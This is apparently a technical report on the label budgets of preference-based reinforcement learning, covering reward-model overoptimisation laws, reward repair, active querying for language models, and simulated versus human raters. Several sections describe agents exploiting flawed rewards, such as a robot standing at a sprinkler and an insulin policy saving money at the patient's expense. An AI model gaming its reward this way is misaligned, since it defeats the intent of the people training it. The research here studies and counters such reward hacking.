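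The peak in true reward is sensitive to $\beta$. In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.40 to 0.35 allows 43% more training before the peak and raises the peak by 25%. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell steadily as reward models got larger, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

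### How many more episodes extra labels buy

In the 2022 experiments, more labels led to higher true reward and less overoptimisation, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels did little better than guessing. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times gave no improvement. The researchers couldn't find a clean formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of labels.

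Later work supports the rise and fall in these curves but doesn't settle its exact form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, the formula fitted well, but a curve like the one for best-of-n sampling fitted about equally well.

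Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of labels, $L$. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the gain over the original policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pL)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $L$ comparisons cover at most $2L$ responses. Even with perfect labels, a policy can only pick the best of those that suit the prompt, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

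Going from 1,000 labels to a million raises this limit from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$ if every response is relevant, or from $2.5\sigma$ to $4.5\sigma$ if one in a hundred is. The formula also suggests that $K$, the distance the policy is allowed to move, should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels $L$, because once the labels are the tighter limit, a larger $K$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many labels would justify raising $K$ by only about 2.3 nats.

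Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater and between 600 and 300,000 labels. For each smaller reward model, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached on new prompts. With the smallest reward model and error-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log L}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{L}$ and 57.1% for $L$. A curve based on $\log L$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the $\sqrt{\log L}$ curve when the labels contained random errors. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

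The results are also weaker evidence about why the formula works. In the theory, labels give no information about responses that nobody compared, yet the reward models improved results on new responses to new prompts. The researchers added labels by adding prompts, so some of the benefit may have come from the variety of prompts. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing responses, but they did not test policies trained by reinforcement learning or use human raters.

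### Staying close and stopping early

Developers usually limit overoptimisation with the penalty for moving away from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a response that the policy writes 1,000 times as often as the original model loses about 0.7 points. For the style tasks, they chose a target distance, 10 nats for positive text and 6 for descriptive text. The software then raised $\lambda$ by up to 2% per update when the policy was too far away and lowered it when the policy was too close.

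The KL penalty may do no more than early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that it made the true reward level off sooner, but that policies at the same KL distance from the initial policy had the same true reward with or without it. The penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance, which widened the gap between that score and the true reward. They warn that this result could depend heavily on training settings.

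If stopping early and penalizing distance from the starting policy are equivalent, stopping early saves episodes. But a policy can also improve without moving further from the starting policy. In an experiment with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that after two million episodes their policies earned well below the best reward possible at the same distance, and longer training closed most of the gap. A penalty lets a developer run those extra episodes with less risk that the policy drifts away.

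Either way, someone has to decide when to stop training the policy, and the reward model's score can't show this because it keeps rising even after training has gone too far. Ziegler and colleagues regularly asked raters to choose among two responses from the original model and two from the current policy, which showed how often raters preferred the policy. They could then add these labels to the reward model's training data, so checking progress took few extra labels.

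### New labels or new weights

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of fresh labels. Suppose a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Adding up the gains gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The extra gain is $\beta d \log k$, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This assumes that every round's reward model is as good as the first, which probably requires a good supply of new labels for each round. The formula therefore doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget between rounds. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

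Ackermann and colleagues tried to update the reward model without any new labels. Their method retrains it on the old pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair with responses $A$ and $B$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi(A \mid x)\,\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_0(A \mid x)\,\pi_0(B \mid x)}.$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write $A$ and half as likely to write $B$, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The method also measures the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original model, since the updated reward model should be more accurate near the latest policy.

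They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model served as the simulated rater, and they updated the smaller reward model every 100,000 episodes. Over three repeats with a 1-billion-parameter model, summaries from ordinary training won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries after 300,000 episodes. Summaries from the new method won 71.4% after 200,000 episodes and 73.6% after 300,000.

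Most of this improvement may come from moving the penalty's starting point. In a separate set of single runs, the win rates were:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Penalty measured from the latest policy, same reward model | 67.5% |
| New penalty and one reweighted reward model | 68.6% |
| New penalty and two reweighted reward models | 71.7% |

The weights were also almost equal, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. This turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. Weakening the ordinary penalty helped too, but not as much as the full method. Some of the old labels' value seems to have gone unused because the penalty held the policy back. Reweighting can't supply judgements about behaviour missing from the labelled pairs, as in Pong.

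### Repairing a reward that the agent exploits

Labels can also correct a handwritten reward. In Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), a 2025 method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the agent first trains on the handwritten reward and finds ways to exploit it. Raters compare its episodes with the reference policy's, and a network learns a correction $g$ to add to the original reward. A new policy then trains on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

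Comparisons alone don't determine the right correction. Suppose a robot has to water tomatoes, and it earns 10 points by standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. The reference policy earns 3 points by watering three of them, and raters prefer it. The software could raise the 3 or lower the 10. Raising the 3 teaches the agent to copy the reference policy and ignore the other tomatoes, so PBRR favours lowering the 10. It adds two terms to the usual loss:

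$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{labels}} + c_1 \cdot \underset{\text{original reward right}}{\text{average}}\big[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\big] + c_2 \cdot \underset{\text{original reward wrong}}{\text{average}}\big[g(\text{preferred})^2\big].$$

The first average discourages changes to the reward when the original reward already ranks the two episodes correctly. The second discourages changes to the preferred episode's reward when that ranking is wrong. Both terms fade as labels accumulate, in case the original reward was too low in some places.

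Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks with simulated labels. The episode counts assume that the paper's batch sizes are in steps:

| Task | How the agent exploits the handwritten reward | Labels per round | Training episodes per round |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Watering tomatoes | Stands at the sprinkler | 361 | 1,000 |
| Motorway traffic | Blocks a slip road to keep the motorway fast | 361 | 27,000 |
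| Insulin dosing | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 | 260 |
| Pandemic policy | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 | 2,000 |

The experiments compared PBRR with five alternatives. One used no labels and trained on the handwritten reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch. One of these used such a penalty, and the other collected labels on pairs where several reward models disagreed. The last two used the usual loss to learn a correction to the handwritten reward, one with the penalty and one without.

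After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of all five alternatives on every task except traffic, where it tied with the disagreement method. That took 722 labels for tomatoes, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, even with a random reference policy. Each result averages only three runs. A person would also need far longer to judge a whole simulated pandemic than a two-second clip.

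Learning from scratch produced a failure much like the Pong volleys. After about 1,800 labels on the tomato task, the disagreement method's agent stayed beside a single tomato. In the labelled pairs, the episode that visited more tomatoes had always been preferred, so the reward model gave points for being next to one, although the true reward counted only the first visit. Here the labelled episodes did come from later policies, so collecting labels online doesn't guarantee an accurate reward model.

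Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, raters have compared the two policies' episodes, and the corrected reward matches their choices. The proof requires error-free labels on every possible pair of episodes, but it suggests that it is sensible to stop collecting labels once the policy stops changing.

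Finally, they trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than in the repair rounds. Performance held steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse on the insulin task. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair rounds, because raters have seen what policies do after that much training, and a longer run may lead to exploits that no label covers.

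## How many labels does a language model need?

Developers have trained language models to write in a particular style with 5,000 human labels and to follow general instructions with about 33,000 human rankings. In a 2026 experiment with a simulated rater, a newer method matched the results of an older one with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. The newer method collects labels on the current model's responses and selects the pairs of responses whose outcome is most uncertain. It seems to need about as many responses as the older method.

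### The early counts

The first experiments used several kinds of label, so their totals are not directly comparable:

| Work | Task | Human labels | What the rater did |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Writing style | 5,000 | Chose the best of four |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summaries | 60,000 | Chose the best of four |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | 64,832 | Chose the better of two |
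| InstructGPT, 2022 | General instructions | About 33,000 | Ranked four to nine |

On the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues got similar results with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels, and worse results only with fewer than 5,000. More labels had a less clear effect on summaries. Raters preferred a policy trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 15,000 in 79% of comparisons on Reddit posts, but only 47% on news articles.

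A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used only slightly more labels on Reddit posts and got summaries that the researchers themselves thought were good. The 2019 policy had beaten human-written summaries in 96% of comparisons, but 71% of the time it copied whole sentences, which the raters favoured. The smaller of the two 2020 models beat human-written summaries in a more believable 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from human-written summaries.

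The number of labels was almost the same, so it can't explain much of the improvement. Several other things had changed. The 2020 models were larger and had learned to summarise before any preference training. The researchers also trained the raters closely and collected labels in large batches. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

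InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons, because a ranking of four responses settles 6 pairs and a ranking of nine settles 36. But the pairs overlap, so they carry less information than separate comparisons would. A ranking of four has 24 possible outcomes and conveys at most 4.6 bits, while a ranking of nine conveys at most 18.5, about half a bit per pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that, because of this overlap, shuffling all the pairs together as if they were independent made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

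### Recent figures and what developers leave out

Recent papers seldom report how many human labels went into a commercial model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) takes its 200,000 training prompts from a collection that Google DeepMind routinely uses to train its models. Its simulated rater is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, but the paper doesn't report how much.

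*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) also gives no total for the human comparisons used to train its reward models for GLM, a family of Chinese language models. It does give the mixture of the data, which was about 40% general conversation, 30% mathematics and 30% code.

The best recent figures therefore come from experiments with simulated raters. They measure how many fewer labels one method needs than another under the same conditions, but not how many labels a developer has to buy.

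### Ten times fewer labels

Asghari and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, that had been trained on example answers but not on preferences. The 200,000 prompts covered writing, coding, summarising, mathematics, science and other subjects. For each prompt, the policy generated two responses and the simulated rater chose one. The rater chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, so it sometimes chose the worse response.

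The researchers measured progress on 1,000 new prompts. Their win rate is the rater's average probability of preferring the trained policy's response to the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement. They compared four algorithms:

- *Offline* training collects every label on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy.
- *Periodic* training collects 25,600 labels at a time on the latest policy's responses. After each round it trains a new reward model and a new policy on all the labels so far.
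- *Online* training updates the existing reward model and policy after every 64 labels.
- *Information-directed exploration* is online training that also chooses which responses to compare.

All four algorithms train the policy in much the same way. The reward model predicts the probability $p$ that a rater would prefer response $Y$ to response $Y'$, and the policy becomes more likely to write $Y$ if $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$ and less likely if $p < \tfrac{1}{2}$. A penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions. Ackermann and colleagues got most of their improvement from a similar change to the penalty, but the penalty can't explain the differences between the algorithms here, because they all use it.

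Earlier online methods had a serious problem. After a certain number of batches, their win rates collapsed. Developers could go back to a policy from before the collapse or delay it with a lower learning rate, but both cost performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, $\epsilon$, to every training signal:

$$\text{signal} = p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon.$$

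Suppose the reward model gives $Y$ an 80% chance of winning. Without the extra term, $Y$ gets a signal of +0.3 and $Y'$ gets −0.3. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05 (an invented value, as the paper doesn't give the real one), the signals become +0.35 and −0.25. The paper calls this an "affirmative nudge" and shows that it works, but doesn't explain why. One possibility is that making a response less likely gives no control over where the freed probability goes, and some of it ends up on responses worse than either of the two. The nudge shifts every update slightly towards text the policy has written.

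Asghari and colleagues also tried online methods that update the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. The best of these did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their own online algorithm.

### Finding the pair most in doubt

Choosing comparisons requires estimating where the reward model is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with three separate reward models, with mixed results. Training a hundred separate models with 9 billion parameters each would take far too much computation, so Asghari and colleagues share almost everything between them. One large network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A hundred small networks, or *heads*, each turn that list into an adjustment to the main reward estimate. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

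Each head has two parts. The first has random weights that never change, so the heads start out making different predictions. The second learns from the labels. Where there are plenty of labels, it learns to cancel out the random part, and the heads make similar predictions. The original differences remain where labels are scarce.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. Each head predicts which response in each pair the rater would prefer, and the software sends the rater the pair on which the predictions vary most. One prompt in the paper is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The heads agreed most about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so the rater's choice between them would be informative.

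All three alternatives did much better than offline training. Information-directed exploration stood out, needing fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that took offline training 200,000. At the 2026 estimate of $1.30 to $1.55 per human label, 20,000 labels would cost about $30,000 and 200,000 would cost about $300,000.

This saving required a combination of labels on current behaviour, the nudge that allowed training to continue, and the heads that chose the questions. The paper shows win rates only as curves, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The same simulated rater gave the labels and judged the results, so it is unclear whether labels from people would give the same saving.

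### The 1,000-fold projection

The paper's most striking figure is that a million labels with information-directed exploration would match a billion offline ones. Nobody has run that experiment. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate after $n$ labels and extended it:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

The win rate is 50% when $n$ equals $a$, then approaches 100% at a speed set by $b$. Halving the gap to 100% takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many labels, so even a small difference in $b$ greatly changes how many are needed. With $b = 0.2$, it takes 32 times as many, and with $b = 0.1$, 1,024 times as many.

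Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels, $m$, that would match $n$ labels with information-directed exploration:

$$m = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{directed}}}\right)^{b_{\text{directed}}/b_{\text{offline}}}.$$

The paper's headline figures imply the ratio of the two exponents, although the paper doesn't state the fitted values. When the number of labels rises 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the number of offline labels needed to match them rises 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. Since $50^{2.18}$ is about 5,000, the ratio must be roughly 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230 instead of 1,000.

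The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is a guess about how two curves continue past 200,000 labels, where the data stop. The projection extends the information-directed curve to 5 times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times. It also assumes that both win rates would eventually approach 100%. Offline training may well level off below that, because its labels cover only the starting model's responses. In that case no number of offline labels would be enough, and the ratio would be meaningless. If information-directed exploration levelled off first, the gain would be smaller.

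### How many responses the saving takes

Asghari and colleagues don't report how many responses their algorithms generated, but the number can be estimated from their description. For every 64 labels, the online algorithm generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, the rater compares one pair per prompt, and the policy is updated. The algorithm then generates 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts and updates the policy again without new labels. That makes 32 responses per label. The offline algorithm generates two responses for the rater to compare and later two more per prompt to train the policy, for a total of four per label.

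| | Offline | Information-directed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labels | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Responses generated per label | 4 | 32 |
| Responses generated in total | 800,000 | 640,000 |
| Responses used to update the policy | 400,000 | Up to 160,000 |
| Policy updates | 3,125 | About 625 |

The estimate assumes that information-directed exploration generates responses at the same rate as online training, though the paper describes the two only as "similar". It also assumes that offline training makes one full pass through the prompts. The researchers kept the offline policy that did best on a set of test prompts, so that policy may have needed fewer than 800,000 responses. If it came from halfway through policy training, the total would be 600,000.

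The number of responses therefore hardly changed, even though the number of labels fell by 90%. Each label was more useful, so the agent could learn from fewer of them without the much longer run that the theoretical trade-offs between labels and episodes might suggest. But a developer whose main cost is generating responses would save little.

The online method also needs raters who can keep up with training. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and training can't continue until each round is finished. If people took ten minutes per batch, training would be paused for about 52 hours in total, a wait that offline training avoids.

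### SEA and the choice of a second response

Two years earlier, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, combined online training with a group of reward heads. Their method, SEA, needed between a half and a fifth as many labels as ordinary online training to reach the same win rates. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training, which is a less strict comparison, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. SEA was also tested on a narrower task, in which models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model as the rater.

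SEA uses *Thompson sampling*, a method from the 1930s for making decisions under uncertainty. The software picks one reward head at random and treats its scores as correct. If the heads give different scores, the top-scoring response can change with the head picked. Once the scores agree, the software keeps choosing the response that all the heads score highly.

That procedure picks the first response in each pair. The best way to pick the second depends on who the raters are. Users of a chatbot want both responses to be good, so SEA picks the response that another random head scores highest. Paid raters don't mind reading a poor response, so SEA can pick the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain.

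The researchers tested both rules and a third that picks the pair with the most uncertainty. The rule for users produced the best responses during training. The rule for paid raters produced the best final policy, and choosing by uncertainty alone came second. Asghari and colleagues choose by uncertainty alone, so they might need even fewer labels if they also required one of the two responses to be a likely winner, although nobody has tested this in their setup.

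SEA also saves labels by training the policy partly on pairs that a randomly chosen head has labelled, which takes no rater time. With the smallest model, adding these pairs improved the policy beyond the gains from choosing better questions.

Gains from exploration at one model size don't always hold at another. One older method that Liu and colleagues tested learned much faster than ordinary online training at 1 billion parameters but no faster at 6.9 billion. Another helped slightly at the smallest size and fell behind at the larger ones. SEA stayed ahead at all three sizes.

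### Bonuses for unfamiliar responses

No rule for choosing pairs from 16 responses will find the best kind of answer if the policy almost never writes it. An *exploration bonus* addresses this by adding a term to the training goal that favours responses the policy has seldom tried.

A common way of writing such a bonus turns out to do nothing. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examined bonuses that reward the reward model for making the best achievable score high:

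$$\text{bonus}(r) = \max_\pi \left\{\text{average of } r - \beta \times \text{KL divergence of } \pi \text{ from } \pi_0\right\}.$$

The bonus is meant to make the reward model give high scores to responses that no label has ruled out. Li and colleagues prove that, with the usual penalty, training produces exactly the same policies with the bonus as without it. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scale, so the software can obtain the whole bonus by raising the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, which leaves the policy unchanged. With some other penalties the bonus is counterproductive, because it favours responses that the original model already writes often.

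Earlier methods with such bonuses still worked because their developers used approximations that happened to avoid the problem. Li and colleagues designed their replacement, GEB, to avoid it. In its simplest form, GEB rewards the policy for making rejected responses less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tie the bonus to the labels collected so far. Their method, DEPO, represents each pair as a list of 512 numbers and gives less familiar pairs a larger bonus, using the same measure of coverage as APO.

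Both papers trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for three rounds with simulated raters. These are the win rates against the starting model, on new prompts like those used in training:

| Training | Mistral, GEB paper | Llama 3, GEB paper | Llama 3, DEPO paper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| XPO, an earlier bonus | 79.7% | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| The paper's own bonus | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% | 74.1% |

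The gains are small. In the DEPO experiment, ordinary training scored 72.5% and SE-POPO, the method designed for lopsided preferences, scored 73.2%, with margins of error of 0.5 to 0.7 points. Neither paper reports how many labels its bonus saves, but the DEPO results allow a rough estimate. DEPO's win rate was 68.9% after two rounds and 74.1% after three. If it rose steadily in between, it passed ordinary training's 72.5% about 70% of the way through the third round, which would save about 10% of the labels.

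Bonuses helped more when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues took a set of 17,000 math problems, removed the 5,000 that their starting model could solve within two attempts, and trained on the rest, using an automatic checker instead of a rater. Across three sets of test problems, the model solved an average of 56.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts when trained without a bonus, and 61.9% to 62.8% when trained with one.

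### When no exploration is needed

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* seems to contradict all this by proving that an algorithm can learn efficiently with no bonus and no measure of uncertainty. In each round, the greedy algorithm compares a response from its current best policy with one from the original model, fits a preference model to all the labels so far, and adopts the best policy under that model. Its total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a million rounds produce about twice as much regret as a thousand.

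In most reinforcement learning problems this would be reckless, because an agent that always trusts its current estimate may give up on a good action after a little bad luck. The penalty for leaving the original model prevents that. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ is one divided by the strength of the penalty, the best policy always satisfies

$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \le e^{\eta}.$$

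No response can become more than $e^\eta$ times rarer than in the original model. The policy therefore keeps sampling every response, and any mistake in its estimates eventually gets corrected.

However, the bound on regret is also proportional to $e^\eta$. That factor is 2.7 when $\eta = 1$, and greedy sampling is clearly good enough, but it rises to 22,000 when $\eta = 10$. Ziegler and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.03 for Reddit summaries. Even if rewards range only from 0 to 1, that gives an $\eta$ of 33 and a factor of about 300 trillion, which is too large for the theorem to give any practical assurance.

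The theory and the experiments agree better than they first appear to. With a strong penalty, the best policy resembles the original model, and ordinary sampling will find it. With a weak penalty, the best policy may depend on responses that the original model almost never writes. If the original model writes a certain answer once in a million attempts and $\eta$ is 5, the best policy can write it at most once in about 6,700 attempts. The greedy algorithm could take a very long time to learn whether that answer is good. In simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as more elaborate methods, but on language models, SEA and information-directed exploration both did better than labelling whatever the policy wrote.

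### More prompts are not more labels

Hou and colleagues tested the effect of adding training prompts, which carry no labels, by training policies on more than 200,000 of them against a fixed reward model. Scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while the reward model's score kept climbing. The paper is often read as showing that RLHF gains little from more data. Asghari and colleagues cite it for the finding that even a large increase in preference data brings insignificant gains, but this experiment did not vary the amount of preference data.

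In this report's terms, they added episodes but no labels, so a plateau is to be expected. Generating more responses to each prompt had a similar effect. The average score on five tests was 50.7 before preference training. With a reward model of 9 billion parameters, it rose to 52.3 with 4 responses per prompt and 53.0 with 16. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, it rose to 53.5 with 4 responses and 53.6 with 16. The larger reward model therefore did better with 4 responses than the smaller one did with 16.

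Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate reward models may be the cause.

Extra prompts can make a policy worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance dropped noticeably when the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper attributes the drop to a scarcity of good prompts.

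Hou and colleagues' reward model did improve with more data. They trained it on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions, each solution marked right or wrong, and tested how well it could pick the best of up to 64 new solutions. More questions and more solutions per question both helped, and with 40 solutions per question the improvement was almost proportional to the number of questions. For the same total number of solutions, data sets with more questions and fewer solutions per question consistently gave better results. For example, 5 solutions to each of 11,000 questions would be better than 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions, though both total 55,000.

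These labels marked correctness, so preference labels may behave differently. If the result carries over, a developer with a fixed number of labels should spread them across as many prompts as possible. The InstructGPT developers instead asked raters to rank up to nine responses to one prompt. Ranking several responses together saves reading time, so the better choice depends on whether the developer is short of labels or of raters' time.

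## Do results with simulated raters hold for real people?

Methods that work with simulated raters have mostly worked with people too, but people usually have to give more labels. On most tasks in the 2017 experiments, people had to give anywhere from the same number of labels as simulated raters to about twice as many. The savings from choosing questions cleverly seem less likely to hold for people, because they disappeared in a test on crowdsourced labels.

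### Why researchers simulate raters

Simulated raters make large experiments practical. In their main comparison, Zhou and Biyik ran five methods, each with and without active querying, on 12 tasks with 12 repeats per task. Each run used 60 labels, for a total of 86,400. People working at the 2017 rate of about 1,000 labels an hour would have needed about 86 hours.

A simulated rater also applies the same standard throughout, so a difference between two methods can't be due to better raters. And because its labels come from a known reward, researchers can grade the policy on that same reward.

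Real raters misread clips, disagree with each other, get tired and work at an uneven pace. In 2017, one simulated robot made irregular progress because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. Some simulated raters also make mistakes. Zhou and Biyik's gave the wrong answer roughly 5% to 15% of the time, and the one used by Asghari and colleagues made random errors too. But these mistakes are independent of each other, and all the answers are based on a single reward, while the choices of a group of people may not fit any single reward.

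A simulated rater's choices can also depend on things that a person can't see. The standard versions of the 2017 robot tasks subtract points for using the motors forcefully, which doesn't show on video. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because it made the reward a poor match for human preferences. With the penalty in place, a simulated rater could prefer one of two clips that look identical to a person.

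### People and programs on the same tasks

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were at least half as efficient as simulated ones, and sometimes equally efficient. On Atari, agents trained on human labels often did only as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. At that rate, 5,500 human labels were about as useful as 3,300 simulated ones, a ratio of 1.67. The researchers suggest that the gap may come from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and the uneven pace of labelling. The ratio is rough because each human result comes from a single run.

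People did better than the simulated rater on the four-legged robot and on Enduro because they rewarded progress. The robot's true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the robot learned more from the raters' judgements of posture than from that simple bonus. Tests with simulated raters can therefore overestimate how many labels are needed if an agent learns poorly from the benchmark's own reward.

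Luu and colleagues made a more recent comparison with VOTP, their method for inferring labels from ten judged pairs. Four people without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm tasks, and the human labels for walking and hopping came from an earlier project. The table adds their results for policies trained with a reward of zero everywhere:

| Recorded behaviour | Zero reward | Simulated labels | Human labels |
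|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopping, half of it expert | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walking, from a partly trained policy | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walking, half of it expert | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

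Human labels gave about 87% of the improvement over zero reward that simulated labels did. The whole shortfall came from the two walking data sets, and on one of them human labels did worse than zero reward. On the other five data sets, the average score was 75.2 with simulated labels and 75.6 with human labels.

The comparison omits an eighth data set, collected from a hopping robot still in training, on which simulated labels failed even in large numbers. Luu and colleagues used human labels for it in their main experiments, and VOTP scored 91.1, slightly above the 87.5 achieved with the true reward. Including this data set would have made human labels compare better with simulated ones. Every run used ten labels, so the experiment can't show how many more human labels would have closed the gap on the walking tasks.

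In Zhou and Biyik's test on crowdsourced labels, active querying did not beat random choice for any of their five methods, although information gain had at least matched random choice with simulated labels. The researchers suspect that the raters wanted different things. If half the raters value speed and half value smooth movement, they will give contradictory answers when comparing a fast, jerky clip with a slow, smooth one, however many times they are asked. Zhou and Biyik's own method is designed for a single rater. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of disagreement and carelessness, but active querying had coped with error rates of 5% to 15% in the simulated labels.

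### How many extra labels random answers cost

Suppose a rater answers at random with probability $q$ and otherwise chooses the better option with probability $p$, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The chance of choosing the better option is then

$$P = (1-q)\,p + \frac{q}{2}.$$

When two options are nearly equal, the better one's small lead in the vote shrinks by a factor of $1-q$, while the chance variation in the vote hardly changes. The number of labels needed for the same accuracy therefore grows by a factor of

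$$\frac{1}{(1-q)^2}.$$

With 10% random answers the factor is 1.23, and with 25% it is 1.78. The cost is higher for lopsided pairs, where the general factor is $P(1-P)/[(1-q)^2\,p(1-p)]$. If 1,000 labels would be enough to measure a reward difference without random answers, the numbers needed are:

| Reward difference | No random answers | 10% random | 25% random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Near 0 | 1,000 | 1,230 | 1,780 |
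| 1 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,990 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,300 | 5,300 |

When two options differ in reward by 3, raters who never answer at random choose the worse one 47 times in 1,000. If 25% of their answers are random, they choose it 161 times, mostly because of those random answers. It is still fairly easy to tell which option is better, but measuring how much better takes many more labels.

These figures assume that the software is given the rate of random answers. If it treated none of the 161 choices as random, it would estimate the difference at about 1.65 instead of 3. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% rate into their reward model for this reason. On close pairs, a rate of about 23% would be needed to produce the Atari ratio of 1.67. A lower rate could produce it on lopsided pairs, and the uneven pace may also have contributed.

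### When people judge by a different rule

Random errors average out as labels accumulate. *Model misspecification*, in which people choose by a different rule from the one built into the reward model, is harder to fix. The usual rule is that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, but they might instead prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible.

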